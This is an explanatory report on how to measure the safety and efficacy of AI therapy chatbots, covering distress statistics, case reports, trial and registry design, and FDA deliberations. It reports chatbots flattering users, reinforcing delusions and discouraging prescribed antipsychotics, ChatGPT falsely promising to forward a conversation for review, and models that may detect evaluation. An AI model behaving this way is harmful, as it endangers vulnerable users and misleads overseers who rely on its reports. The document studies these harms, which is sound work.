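These figures are much better than usual for mental health apps, partly because the study kept only people who had answered a second survey. In 2019, Amit Baumel and colleagues published usage data for 93 popular mental health apps. The median app had about 3% of its users left 30 days after installation. Newer chatbots may keep more users, but the people still using an app after a year will probably be a small and unusually satisfied group. A company that calculated its rate of harm from these people's records would leave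 out everyone who had a bad experience in the first month and deleted the app.

### What companies report about users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

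| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. The number of users has since grown to more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and then to more than a billion, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates. If the old rates still held, a billion users would include 1.5 million who show signs of suicidal planning each week.

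As with Verily's crisis filter, some of the users OpenAI flags will be false alarms, as the company acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would make up 0.05% of users, or about 70% of the reported 0.07%. Missed cases would bias the figure in the opposite direction. The choice of definition can matter even more. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% concerned mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one.

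A weekly rate also doesn't show how long people's problems last. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, they would make up 0.15% of users over a year, but if they were different people each week, the yearly total would be nearly 8%. The first pattern would suggest a small group with persistent problems, and the second a much larger group with brief crises. Only records that follow individuals over time can distinguish the two.

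The rates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse either. People have suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and someone in crisis may open ChatGPT because of the crisis. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. This is encouraging, but it measures only the model's replies, and fewer bad replies may or may not have led to fewer suicide attempts. The clinicians who rated the replies also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

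Outsiders are starting to get more access. In August 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, released a dataset based on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health. Stanford HAI wants companies to report in a standard format and share the data with academic researchers. In a comment to the FDA, it welcomed SB 243, a California law that requires developers of companion chatbots to send the state annual statistics related to suicide. Standard reports and the California statistics should make companies easier to compare, but neither conversation data nor annual totals cover what happens to users after they log off.

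### Case reports of delusions

Case reports give details that company statistics lack. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and had long conversations about it with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

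The man gave the doctors a transcript. In it, ChatGPT told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. It also praised his supposed awakening, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug at first and gave the chatbot's advice as one reason. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan restricted his use of chatbots. He recovered over the following weeks.

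Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because he stopped taking drugs, slept more and received treatment at the same time as he gave up ChatGPT. The case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, because a transcript records the advice and the patient himself linked it to his refusal.

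Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, beginning three months before she went to hospital. Some of the replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and periods of confusion, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic and was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, or he may have withdrawn into it because he was still ill.

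Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, over nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages when Adler examined the case. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it would pass the conversation to OpenAI for review, so the company's reporting system could easily have missed the harm. A therapy product therefore needs a way to report harm that doesn't go through the chatbot.

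Case reports can suggest how a harm might occur, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that they cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Counting them can also mislead. The numbered list of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary (number 21) and a review of other studies (number 22), so the highest number is not a count of patients.

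Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched more systematically. According to Futurism, a technology news site, they went through the health records of about 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened symptoms in dozens of patients. PsyPost reports that doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots and that the search terms focused mostly on ChatGPT, so the researchers probably missed many cases. They also can't calculate a rate of harm, because they don't know how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot without trouble. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful use. Some of that increase could come from wider use of chatbots, or from staff who started recording the problem after reading about it.

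Many of these cases also involve models that companies have since replaced. Transluce tested 77 versions of AI systems with simulated users in crisis. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%. The published cases may therefore overstate the danger of current chatbots, although 36% is still high.

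### Better ways to use the records

A registry is a list of people who start a treatment, and researchers follow them whether or not they continue. People would join a therapy chatbot's registry when they signed up for the chatbot, before anyone knew how they would do. Researchers would contact them at fixed times by phone, text or email instead of through the app, so deleting the app would not remove them from the results. The registry would also need to record which version of the model each person was using and when it changed. The FDA's TEMPO pilot will collect data on real patients, but only under a clinician's supervision, so unsupervised products would need their own registry.

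Researchers can then build a comparison group by matching. They use information from before each person started, such as age, diagnoses, medication and recent scores, to estimate how likely that person was to start using the chatbot. They then pair each user with a non-user who was about equally likely to start. However, the records may not contain the real reason someone started, such as a divorce or a frightening week, so the users may still be worse off than their matches.

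Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a comparison group of people who sought some other help in the same week. Someone who has just joined a waiting list for therapy has probably also reached a low point, and their score should fall by a similar amount without treatment. Researchers can test the matching on an outcome that a chatbot could hardly affect, such as treatment for a broken tooth. If users and non-users differ on that too, the groups probably differed from the start.

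The company knows who talked to the chatbot and when, but not who later went to hospital. The Danish psychiatrists had the opposite problem. If users agree when they sign up, an independent body can link the company's records to health records and give researchers a version without names. The hospital, prescription and death records will include people who stopped answering surveys. Linked records also show the order of events. If a person's psychiatric appointments became more frequent before their first conversation with the chatbot, the chatbot didn't start the decline, although it may have made it worse. Linkage also has a selection problem, because people with paranoid beliefs may be less willing to agree to it.

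Researchers could also use linked data to choose which conversations to read. Tech Policy Press reports that Jared Moore, whose test questions Hull and colleagues had used on Ash, decided simulations weren't enough and wanted to study real chat logs. Logs that people donate after a delusional episode can show how it developed, but not how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Suppose 100 people in a registry of 100,000 have a first psychotic episode. Researchers could select 400 similar users who did not have one, and ask clinicians to read all 500 chat histories up to the date of the episode without knowing who had had one. If flattery or talk of special powers were much more common among the 100, that would be far stronger evidence than a series of case reports.

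### Questions that need records from public use

Some safety questions would require a larger trial than anyone could realistically run. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 people with depression die by suicide each year, and a chatbot doubles that rate. A trial would need about 65 deaths in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it would have to follow roughly 87,000 people for a year. The REEACT trial took more than six years with 691 people. A registry linked to death records could include enough people, but researchers would have to rule out that people at higher risk were more likely to choose the chatbot.

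Records of existing use may also be the only evidence available of harm to people whom trials exclude. Ash's researchers left out users with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts. Those people can still download a chatbot, but it would be hard to justify assigning them to one without supervision. Public records could show whether people use fewer services staffed by people once chatbots are common, and whether those who wait longer to see a doctor arrive in a worse state.

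Updates and closures create natural experiments. When a company replaces its model, all users switch at about the same time, whether they are doing well or badly. Researchers could compare the rate of psychiatric emergencies in the months before and after the switch, and use a similar product that didn't change to check whether something else caused the difference. If a company shut down its chatbot, thousands of people would lose access on the same day without having chosen to stop. Following them for a year would show how many relapsed and how many had depended on the product to stay well.

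## How to design a trial of unsupervised AI therapy

None of the chatbot trials described so far randomly assigned patients to use the same AI either with or without a clinician reviewing the conversations. Researchers would have to work up to that comparison in stages, because they would first need good reason to think the AI is safe on its own.

| Stage | Who takes part | What it tests | Example of a condition for moving on |
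|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 independent staged crises | Dangerous replies | No failures |
| Supervised study | 200 patients for 12 weeks | How often clinicians step in, and why | Fewer than six serious events |
| Randomised trial | 1,446 patients for 12 weeks | The AI alone against the supervised AI and an active control | The AI alone beats the control and is less than 1.5 PHQ-9 points worse than the supervised AI |
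| Follow-up | The same patients, for up to 24 months | Relapse and slow harms | Both results still hold at 12 months |
| Registry | Tens of thousands of users | Rare harms | None, because it continues while the product is in use |

The numbers are examples, and a regulator could reasonably choose stricter ones.

### The stages before the main trial

Patricia Arean recommended a similar order to the FDA's advisers in November 2025 (transcript, FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). She used to direct the division of the US National Institute of Mental Health that studies treatments and services, and is a paid consultant to Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. She said the first step, before any trial, is to state clearly what problem the chatbot is meant to solve. An efficacy trial then tests the chatbot under careful conditions. Researchers verify who the participants are, because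 samples recruited through social media have become less trustworthy. Humans supervise the conversations and can intervene in real time, and expert raters check whether the chatbot keeps to its method of therapy. An effectiveness trial follows with more people in ordinary settings, where supervision can be looser.

Arean also suggested that developers could save time by setting simple pass marks in advance and moving straight from the first trial to the second once the chatbot meets them. The institute has funded small businesses this way.

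Her plan does not test unsupervised use, because she expects some supervision even in the effectiveness trial. The FDA's advisers discussed the next step, a trial showing that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement.

An AI that produces good transcripts in simulation may not help patients recover, so passing the simulation stage should justify only a supervised study. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the FDA's committee, warned that current models can in some sense detect when they are being evaluated. The simulated messages should therefore resemble real ones, with typing errors and abrupt changes of subject.

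In the supervised study, clinicians review every conversation and log each intervention. Some serious events will happen even if the AI is harmless. The rate in the REEACT trial is roughly 1% of patients every 12 weeks, so 200 patients would have about two events in that time. A rule that stops the programme at six events would then stop a harmless AI less than 2% of the time. If the true rate were 4%, the rule would stop the programme about 81% of the time. At 2%, it would do so only about 21% of the time, so a study of this size would probably miss a doubling of risk.

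Researchers can also use the supervised study to decide who should enter the main trial. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, wanted few exclusions, because companies tend to exclude the people who will later use the product. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, would start with people who have milder symptoms and leave out those with suicidal thoughts. Researchers could satisfy both by enrolling a wide range of patients in the supervised study, then limiting the unsupervised group to the kinds of patients who did well. The product's label would then need the same limits.

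Patients with mild depression, such as those who start with a PHQ-9 score of 8, have little room to improve, so their scores after a good treatment and a poor one may differ by only a point. Researchers who run a trial in this group could easily conclude that supervision makes no difference even if it does.

### What three groups can show

The main trial randomly assigns patients to the AI alone, the same version of the AI with clinicians reviewing the conversations, or an active control. All three groups keep their existing care.

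A trial without the control group would have the same weakness as the Limbic Care trial, where a tie could mean that both treatments worked or that neither did. A trial without the supervised group could show that the AI alone works, but not how much benefit patients lose without supervision. With all three groups, researchers can first check that the supervised AI beats the control, because otherwise a tie between the two AI groups means very little.

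*Anna vs. Judith* shows why a tie between two therapies is hard to interpret. In this trial, 102 adults with social anxiety disorder used AI CBT, used AI psychodynamic therapy, or stayed on a waitlist. After four weeks, anxiety had fallen by 0.72 standard deviations with AI CBT and 0.79 with AI psychodynamic therapy, which was not a significant difference. But it had also fallen by 0.54 in the waitlist group, and neither therapy was significantly better than waiting. With about 34 people per group, the true difference between the therapies could have been nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, so the trial didn't show that they were equally good.

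To claim that its AI works unsupervised, a company should have to show that the AI alone beats the control and is nearly as good as the supervised AI. Because the claim requires both results, the researchers don't need to use a stricter significance threshold to account for running two tests, but they do need enough patients to have a good chance of passing both.

### Choosing the margin and the number of patients

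The comparison between the two AI groups is a non-inferiority trial. Researchers calculate the confidence interval for the difference and check whether the bad end stays inside the margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. If the two treatments are truly equal, the number of patients needed per group is:

n = 2 × SD² × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a treatment that is worse by the full margin. For a risk of 2.5% (a one-sided alpha of 0.025), z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of passing a treatment that is truly as good, and is 1.28 for 90% power. With an SD of 6 and a margin of 1.5 PHQ-9 points, the calculation goes like this:

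- (1.96 + 1.28)² is about 10.51.
- 2 × 6² × 10.51 is about 757.
- 757 / 1.5² is about 337.

If 30% of patients drop out, each group must start with 337 / 0.7, or about 482.

| Margin (PHQ-9 points) | Patients with a final score, per group | Patients to enrol, per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 337 | 482 | 1,446 |
| 1 | 757 | 1,082 | 3,246 |
| 0.85 | 1,048 | 1,498 | 4,494 |

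At the rate REEACT recruited patients, the smallest trial in the table would need about 174 general practices.

The margin is the number in the design most open to dispute. It has to be smaller than the benefit of the supervised treatment, or the AI alone could pass while doing no better than the control. In the pooled trials of online CBT, guided programs beat usual care by 1.7 points at the end of treatment but by only 0.5 at 12 months. With a 1.5-point margin, the AI alone could pass despite losing nearly all of the benefit at the end of treatment, or despite doing worse than usual care at 12 months. Drug trials often require the new treatment to keep at least half of the established benefit. Half of 1.7 is 0.85, which is the basis for the last row of the table.

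Suppose the trial with 337 final scores per group finds that patients using the AI alone end 0.4 points worse than supervised patients. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 points better to 1.3 points worse. With this result, the AI would pass if the margin were 1.5 points but fail if it were 1 point. The researchers must therefore register the margin, with their reasons for it, before enrolling anyone.

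The formula makes the optimistic assumption that the treatments are equally effective. If the AI alone is truly 0.5 points worse, it is only 1 point inside the 1.5-point margin, and the trial needs 757 scores per group instead of 337. Adjusting for each patient's starting score reduces the number needed, by a quarter if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5.

The comparison with the control may be the harder test. With 337 scores per group, the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-point advantage. But earlier chatbots beat workbooks, group therapy and ChatGPT by 0.7 points or less. If the true advantage is 0.7 points, the trial has about a one in three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 1,540 scores per group. Before people choose the product, they should know if its benefit over a sham chatbot is that small, even though a company might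 object to paying for such a large trial to prove it.

Average scores can also hide serious failures. If 2% of patients end up 15 points worse without supervision and the rest do as well as they would have with it, the average changes by only 0.3 points. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues more broadly that similar symptom scores alone do not make AI and human therapy equivalent. The trial should therefore set separate limits for deterioration and daily functioning.

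### The sham chatbot and blinding

Depressed patients often improve on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who received the real treatment. According to an FDA briefing paper, people should spend about as much time on the sham product as on the real one, find it as easy to use, and see similar graphics and content.

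A sham is difficult to design for a chatbot. Pamela Scott, who leads the FDA team that reviews psychiatric devices, asked the committee what an ideal one would be. Goodman suggested a chatbot that offers relaxation exercises and support. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, wanted several comparisons, including a chatbot that talks about the weather. The neurologist Ray Dorsey proposed giving both groups a basic app with wellness advice, such as getting more exercise, and adding the therapy chatbot for the treatment group.

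People who signed up for help with depression would probably recognize a chatbot that talks only about the weather as a sham. A warm, supportive chatbot would be more convincing, but might relieve depression by itself. The right control depends on the claim being tested. If a company claims that its CBT techniques work, the sham should be as friendly as the product but leave the techniques out. If it claims that the whole product helps, a plain app with written advice is a fairer comparison, although harder to blind.

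A language model used as a sham may start giving therapy. If a patient writes that nobody likes them, the model may question that belief, which is a standard CBT technique, because it has learned from a great deal of text about therapy. The researchers should have raters score unlabelled transcripts from the sham and the therapy chatbot for how much therapy each delivered. Both must have the same crisis filter, because it would be unethical to make the sham less safe.

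The FDA wants someone independent to evaluate the blinding procedures before the main trial starts. The Woebot trial suggests that blinding is achievable when both groups use a chatbot. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, the report of the Limbic Care trial, attributes that trial's lack of blinding to the nature of the digital treatments. That reason applies when comparing an app with a PDF, but much less when comparing two chatbots.

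Researchers should tell patients whether a clinician is reading their conversations, because knowing that someone is reading may be part of what makes supervision work. Patients who wrongly believed that a clinician was reading might also wait for help that never came. Patients in the AI-alone and sham groups can be told that nobody reads their conversations, but not which chatbot they have. Interviewers who don't know which group a patient is in can then assess these two groups and the supervised group.

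According to the FDA's paper, the length of the study should depend on the condition, the expected length of treatment and the claim on the label. Arean recommended a follow-up of around three months because, with many conditions, people can relapse more than a year later. Her reason seems to support a much longer follow-up.

### When the control group uses ChatGPT

People in the control group can use a general chatbot on their phones. If 30% of them used ChatGPT for support and gained the 2.47 points it added in the trial by Kuta, the group's average would improve by about 0.7 points. If a therapy chatbot's true advantage were 1.5 points, its advantage would then appear to be about half that, and the trial would need about 1,300 scores per group instead of 337.

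Researchers should ask participants in every group at each survey which public chatbots they used, for how long and for what. Banning these chatbots wouldn't work, because researchers couldn't enforce the ban and participants would learn not to mention breaking it. Researchers could also record past use before the trial and balance the groups on it. These steps don't remove the effect of this use on the results, but they show how large it might be.

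ChatGPT use in the control group is only partly a flaw, because many of the product's potential customers use ChatGPT too. A fourth group of 482 people, told to use a named public chatbot, would show directly whether the product is better than that chatbot, but it would make the trial a third larger.

The same problem is more worrying in the comparison between the two AI groups. Patients who ignore their assigned treatment, or replace it with ChatGPT, make the groups more alike. In an ordinary trial, this makes it harder to show that a treatment works, which errs on the side of caution. In a non-inferiority trial, the company wants the groups to look similar, so the same behaviour can help an inferior treatment pass. If supervision adds 2 points of improvement for people who use the product, and 30% of both groups never open it, the average gap falls to 1.4 points, which is within a 1.5-point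 margin. The researchers should also analyse only the patients who used the product as intended, and be wary if the two analyses disagree.

### Missing scores

A 30% dropout rate is realistic, since both the Kai trial and REEACT lost more than that by their last follow-up. Enrolling extra patients makes up for the smaller sample but doesn't fix the bias that arises if people with worse outcomes are more likely to drop out.

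Arean told the committee that analysing missing data is essential at the effectiveness stage, according to the FDA's minutes. The usual first step is to estimate each missing score from the answers of patients with similar earlier scores. This works if the people who left resemble those who stayed. Researchers can then assume progressively worse scores for the missing patients until the trial's conclusion changes, which is called a tipping-point analysis.

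In the earlier example, the confidence interval ended at 1.3 points worse, about 0.2 inside the margin. If 30% of scores are missing, the result fails once the missing AI-alone patients are about 0.65 points worse than estimated (0.2 / 0.3). That is less than a one-step change in the answer to one PHQ-9 item, so the trial's success would depend on an assumption nobody could check. With 10% missing, the result is much sturdier, because it fails only if those patients are about 2 points worse than estimated.

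Preventing missing data is therefore worth a lot of money. The researchers can pay people for answering surveys, as Limbic did, and phone those who don't reply. Arean warned that payments carry risks in remote trials. They could plausibly attract people who invent symptoms, so the researchers should also verify identities. Patients who delete the app must stay in the study.

### Rescue care and stopping rules

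The researchers can't leave participants in the AI-alone group without help for 12 weeks. Every participant should answer a short questionnaire at fixed times, and a clinician should phone them the same day if their answers show, for example, a rise of 6 points to a score of 20 or more, or any sign of suicidal intent. The rules must be the same in all three groups. The clinicians who make the calls should see the questionnaires but not the conversations, or the AI-alone group would gradually become a supervised one.

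Even this arrangement makes the trial safer than a product that people use without a questionnaire or phone call. A company that wants to rely on the trial's result should have to build the same safety system into its product, because otherwise the trial is evidence about a different service.

Rescue care can also hide the AI's failures. Suppose 10% of patients using the AI alone need rescue, compared with 4% of supervised patients, and rescue improves their final scores by 10 points. Rescue then improves the average score by 1 point in the AI-alone group and 0.4 in the supervised group, hiding 0.6 points of the difference between them. The trial should therefore report one result using everyone's actual scores and another counting anyone who needed rescue as a treatment failure. Clinicians stepping in during supervised use doesn't count as rescue, because it is part of the treatment being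 tested.

An independent safety board, usually of clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the company, should examine the results by group while the trial is running. The board needs rules written in advance, because repeated checks make false positives more likely. Testing for a difference five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

The stopping rules should not let the trial end early because the AI looks effective, since the trial exists largely to find out whether the benefit lasts. They should require a much quicker response to evidence of harm, even if this causes some false alarms. For example, suppose that the AI-alone and supervised groups have 10 serious events between them. If supervision made no difference, the chance that eight or more would be in the AI-alone group is about 5.5%. That would be weak evidence in a journal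 article, but a sensible board would stop enrolling people in that group and read the transcripts. It should also read the transcript after any suicide attempt.

The main trial still can't rule out an increase in serious harm. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power requires about 2,300 people per group, and with 482 per group the chance of detecting it is only about one in four. Deterioration on the PHQ-9 is a better early warning because it is more common. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% would require about 550 people per group.

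### Keeping patients in the study afterwards

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a recent review, found that relatively few trials had followed participants after the intervention ended. This trial would measure all three groups at two, four, six, 12 and 24 months, because relapses cluster early but harms that develop slowly may not appear until later. The researchers should send the questionnaires themselves rather than through the app.

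To learn whether the benefit lasts after people lose the chatbot, the researchers could randomly assign those in the two AI groups who are well at the 12-month measurement to keep the chatbot or lose it. If 40% of the 964 people in those groups were well, each half would have about 190 people, enough to detect a rise in relapse from 30% to 45%, which takes about 160 per half at 80% power. Patients would have to agree to this at the start, and those who lost access and relapsed should get it back.

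A registry could track harms that are too rare for the trial to detect. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would require about 23,500 people per group. Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie of Healthsperien, a health policy consultancy, asked the FDA for a national registry to follow long-term outcomes. Researchers could also use a stepped-wedge design, one of the alternatives Arean described to the committee, in which clinics that plan to introduce the product start in random order until all of them use it. Every clinic provides data from before and after it starts, and the random order makes it harder to mistake a general trend for an effect of the chatbot. If the model is updated halfway through the rollout, however, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the new version from seasonal effects.

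### When the model changes

If recruitment took a year, the last 24-month score would arrive three years after the first patient joined, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team told the FDA that slow, product-by-product approval could guarantee that products are obsolete by the time they reach patients. Instead, he wanted the agency to assess how a company develops its products.

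The simplest approach is to freeze the version of the AI being tested. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), a study of an AI that finds suitable trials for patients, the researchers fixed or recorded the code, the instructions to the model, the underlying model, the output settings and the retrieval method. They advise revalidating the system as a new version after any substantive change to the model, the instructions or the retrieval system. A therapy trial should also freeze the crisis filter and the format of any stored memory.

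Many chatbot companies rent their model from a larger company, which can change or withdraw it. Torous described this arrangement to the committee as two intertwined products. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts and technical controls. A company could require its supplier to keep the same version available for the whole trial. It could also send the model the same few hundred test messages every day and investigate any shift in the replies. Running an openly available model on the company's own computers avoids the risk of a supplier changing it, although the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

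Freezing the chatbot for the whole trial can be unethical. If clinicians discover in month four that it mishandles eating disorders, it should not stay that way for two years. *Trials of Intervention Principles*, a proposal about digital treatments that predates generative chatbots, argues that locking software with known deficiencies makes a trial less useful. It proposes testing the principle behind the software while the software itself improves. *IDEAS (Integrate, Design, Assess, and Share)*, a framework for developing digital health tools, also accepts continuous refinement but warns that dramatic changes can undermine the trial's validity.

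Testing a principle works well for fixed lessons, where a clearer button or a shorter video leaves the treatment much the same. It works less well for generative AI, because "a chatbot that teaches CBT skills" could describe two models equally well even if only one of them flatters patients. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist on the committee, pointed to a GPT-4o update that made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update. A therapy app that always used the latest version would have passed that change on to its patients. It is safer to decide in advance which changes count as small.

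| Change during the trial | Example | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An outdated helpline number | Make it at once and record it |
| Safety repair | A retrained crisis filter | Rerun the staged crises, tell the safety board, then update every group |
| New therapy content | A different set of exercises | Wait, or give it only to newly assigned patients as a separate group |
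| New underlying model | A replacement from the supplier | Treat it as a new version |

Researchers can add new versions of the AI to a trial if they design it to continue. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes platform trials, which study a disease instead of a single treatment and add new treatments as they become available. A platform trial of AI therapy could keep enrolling patients in one control group and add version B in the ninth month. With 337 final scores per group, two separate trials would need 1,348 scores, but one trial of two versions with a shared control group would need 1,011. The reduction is smaller if B arrives late, because the researchers should compare B only with control patients who joined during the same months. Earlier control patients may have joined in a different season, or before a better public chatbot came out.

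Testing more versions makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If a company tested five useless versions against the control, each with a 2.5% risk of a false positive, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one would pass. The company should therefore register every version it tests, and the researchers should use a stricter significance threshold when there are more versions.

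A bridging study is a smaller study that tests whether an older version's results apply to a newer one. The new version could first run in the background, with its replies recorded but not shown to patients. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this shadow deployment. Clinicians can then compare both versions' replies to the same real messages, but they can't see how patients would have reacted to the new version's replies.

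The next step would be a short randomised comparison of the old and new versions. If it measures depression, it would still need 337 scores per group for a margin of 1.5 points, or 190 for a margin of 2 points. It would save time because a six-week comparison can stand in for a two-year one if both versions do equally well early on. Relying on early results is a reasonable bet for relapse but a poor one for dependence, which may develop only later.

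Researchers should test each new version against the original rather than the previous version. If each version is allowed to be 1 point worse than the one before it, four updates could make the therapy 4 points worse without any version failing a test. That loss would exceed Therabot's advantage over a waitlist. If the original model is no longer available, researchers can compare the new version with the sham again.

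Companies can agree on some updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For software that adapts, the FDA's briefing paper adds limits on automatic updates, continued performance tracking, and notification if the device departs from its intended function.

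A plan like this suits the first two rows of the table. A company could commit to retraining its crisis filter only if the new filter catches at least as many staged crises as the old one. The plan is much less suited to replacing the underlying model, because it has to describe changes in advance and nobody knows how next year's model will talk to a depressed patient. It could still commit the company to a bridging study, with the margin and the number of patients already fixed. Arean similarly advised that if a chatbot develops new ways of helping people, researchers should test them in a separate trial, potentially against the original AI.

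Published results are useful only if readers can tell which version produced them. Under two reporting standards from 2020, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for results, researchers should state the version of the AI. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also report how they identified and analysed the AI's errors, and whether others can access the AI. Under CONSORT-EHEALTH, an older checklist for online treatments that Kuta used, they should report whether the content was frozen or changed during the trial. For the period before a trial, *Guidance for reporting intervention development studies in health research (GUIDED)* calls for developers to report how the treatment changed from its first design. A therapy company could meet all four by publishing a dated list of versions, with the number of patients who used each one and the serious events that occurred with each.

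## Whether a long trial should be required before release

A trial with a 24-month follow-up would take about three years to finish. Regulators have to decide how much of the follow-up evidence a company needs before it can sell an unsupervised AI therapist, and how much it may collect from customers afterwards. The FDA has heard strong arguments on both sides and has not settled the question.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

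According to the FDA's minutes, the advisers who met in November 2025 wanted different amounts of evidence for different versions of the hypothetical depression chatbot. Their advice does not bind the FDA.

| Version of the chatbot | What the advisers wanted to see |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Better controls than a waitlist, few exclusions, measures of daily functioning, and testing that begins under clinician oversight |
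| Sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis | Mild cases only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and long-term data showing minimal risk |
| Sold over the counter, and diagnoses depression itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven ways to rule out other illnesses, and extensive randomised trials |
| Sold over the counter for several conditions related to sadness | All of this to a still higher standard, plus years of further research |
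| Prescribed to people aged 21 or under | Large trials in that age group and continuous clinician oversight |

The advisers also wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration". The FDA's summary includes this request in its discussion of the over-the-counter versions, along with the idea that a trial should show the AI alone performing as well as a version with human involvement. The advisers wanted long trials mainly to establish safety, and they did not say how many months would be enough.

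Pamela Scott of the FDA told the advisers that makers of a simpler product, therapy software without AI that is sold for use alongside usual care, must already run well-controlled clinical trials. Those trials can be short. The FDA has also generally approved antidepressants based on trials of six to eight weeks, and drug companies usually study relapse separately. Requiring every AI therapist to complete a two-year trial before release would therefore be stricter than the usual rule for antidepressants.

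### Testing a chatbot like a clinician

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 explores a different approach, based on how doctors train and qualify. Manufacturers would first run many automated tests of the finished product, perhaps with help from independent testers, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas the tests could cover. Several apply to therapy, including how quickly the software calls for help as a crisis develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it drifts out of its role in a long conversation. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as failures.

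The FDA suggests five ways to confirm the results:

- **Retrospective evaluation.** The software responds to recorded messages from real patients.
- **Shadow deployment.** It runs during real care, but its output doesn't affect the patient.
- **Standardised patients.** It talks to trained actors.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
- **Prospective study.** Researchers enrol patients and follow them, sometimes in a randomised trial.

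The agency says that not every device would need a prospective study. That is reasonable for software that calculates an insulin dose, because an expert can check the answer immediately. A therapist's reply is much harder to judge, because its value depends partly on how the patient feels weeks later. Of the five methods, only the prospective study is designed to measure that.

The standard of comparison is also undecided. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". For therapy, this could mean comparing the AI's replies with a typical therapist's, which costs little, or comparing their patients' outcomes, which requires a trial. An AI whose replies compare well could still have worse patient outcomes.

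An AI that treats depression by itself would rank high on the FDA's scale of independence, so the agency may well want a prospective study, though it has not said so. The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is strong. That monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. These checks would help find bad replies, but they would not show whether users recover more often than they would have without the product.

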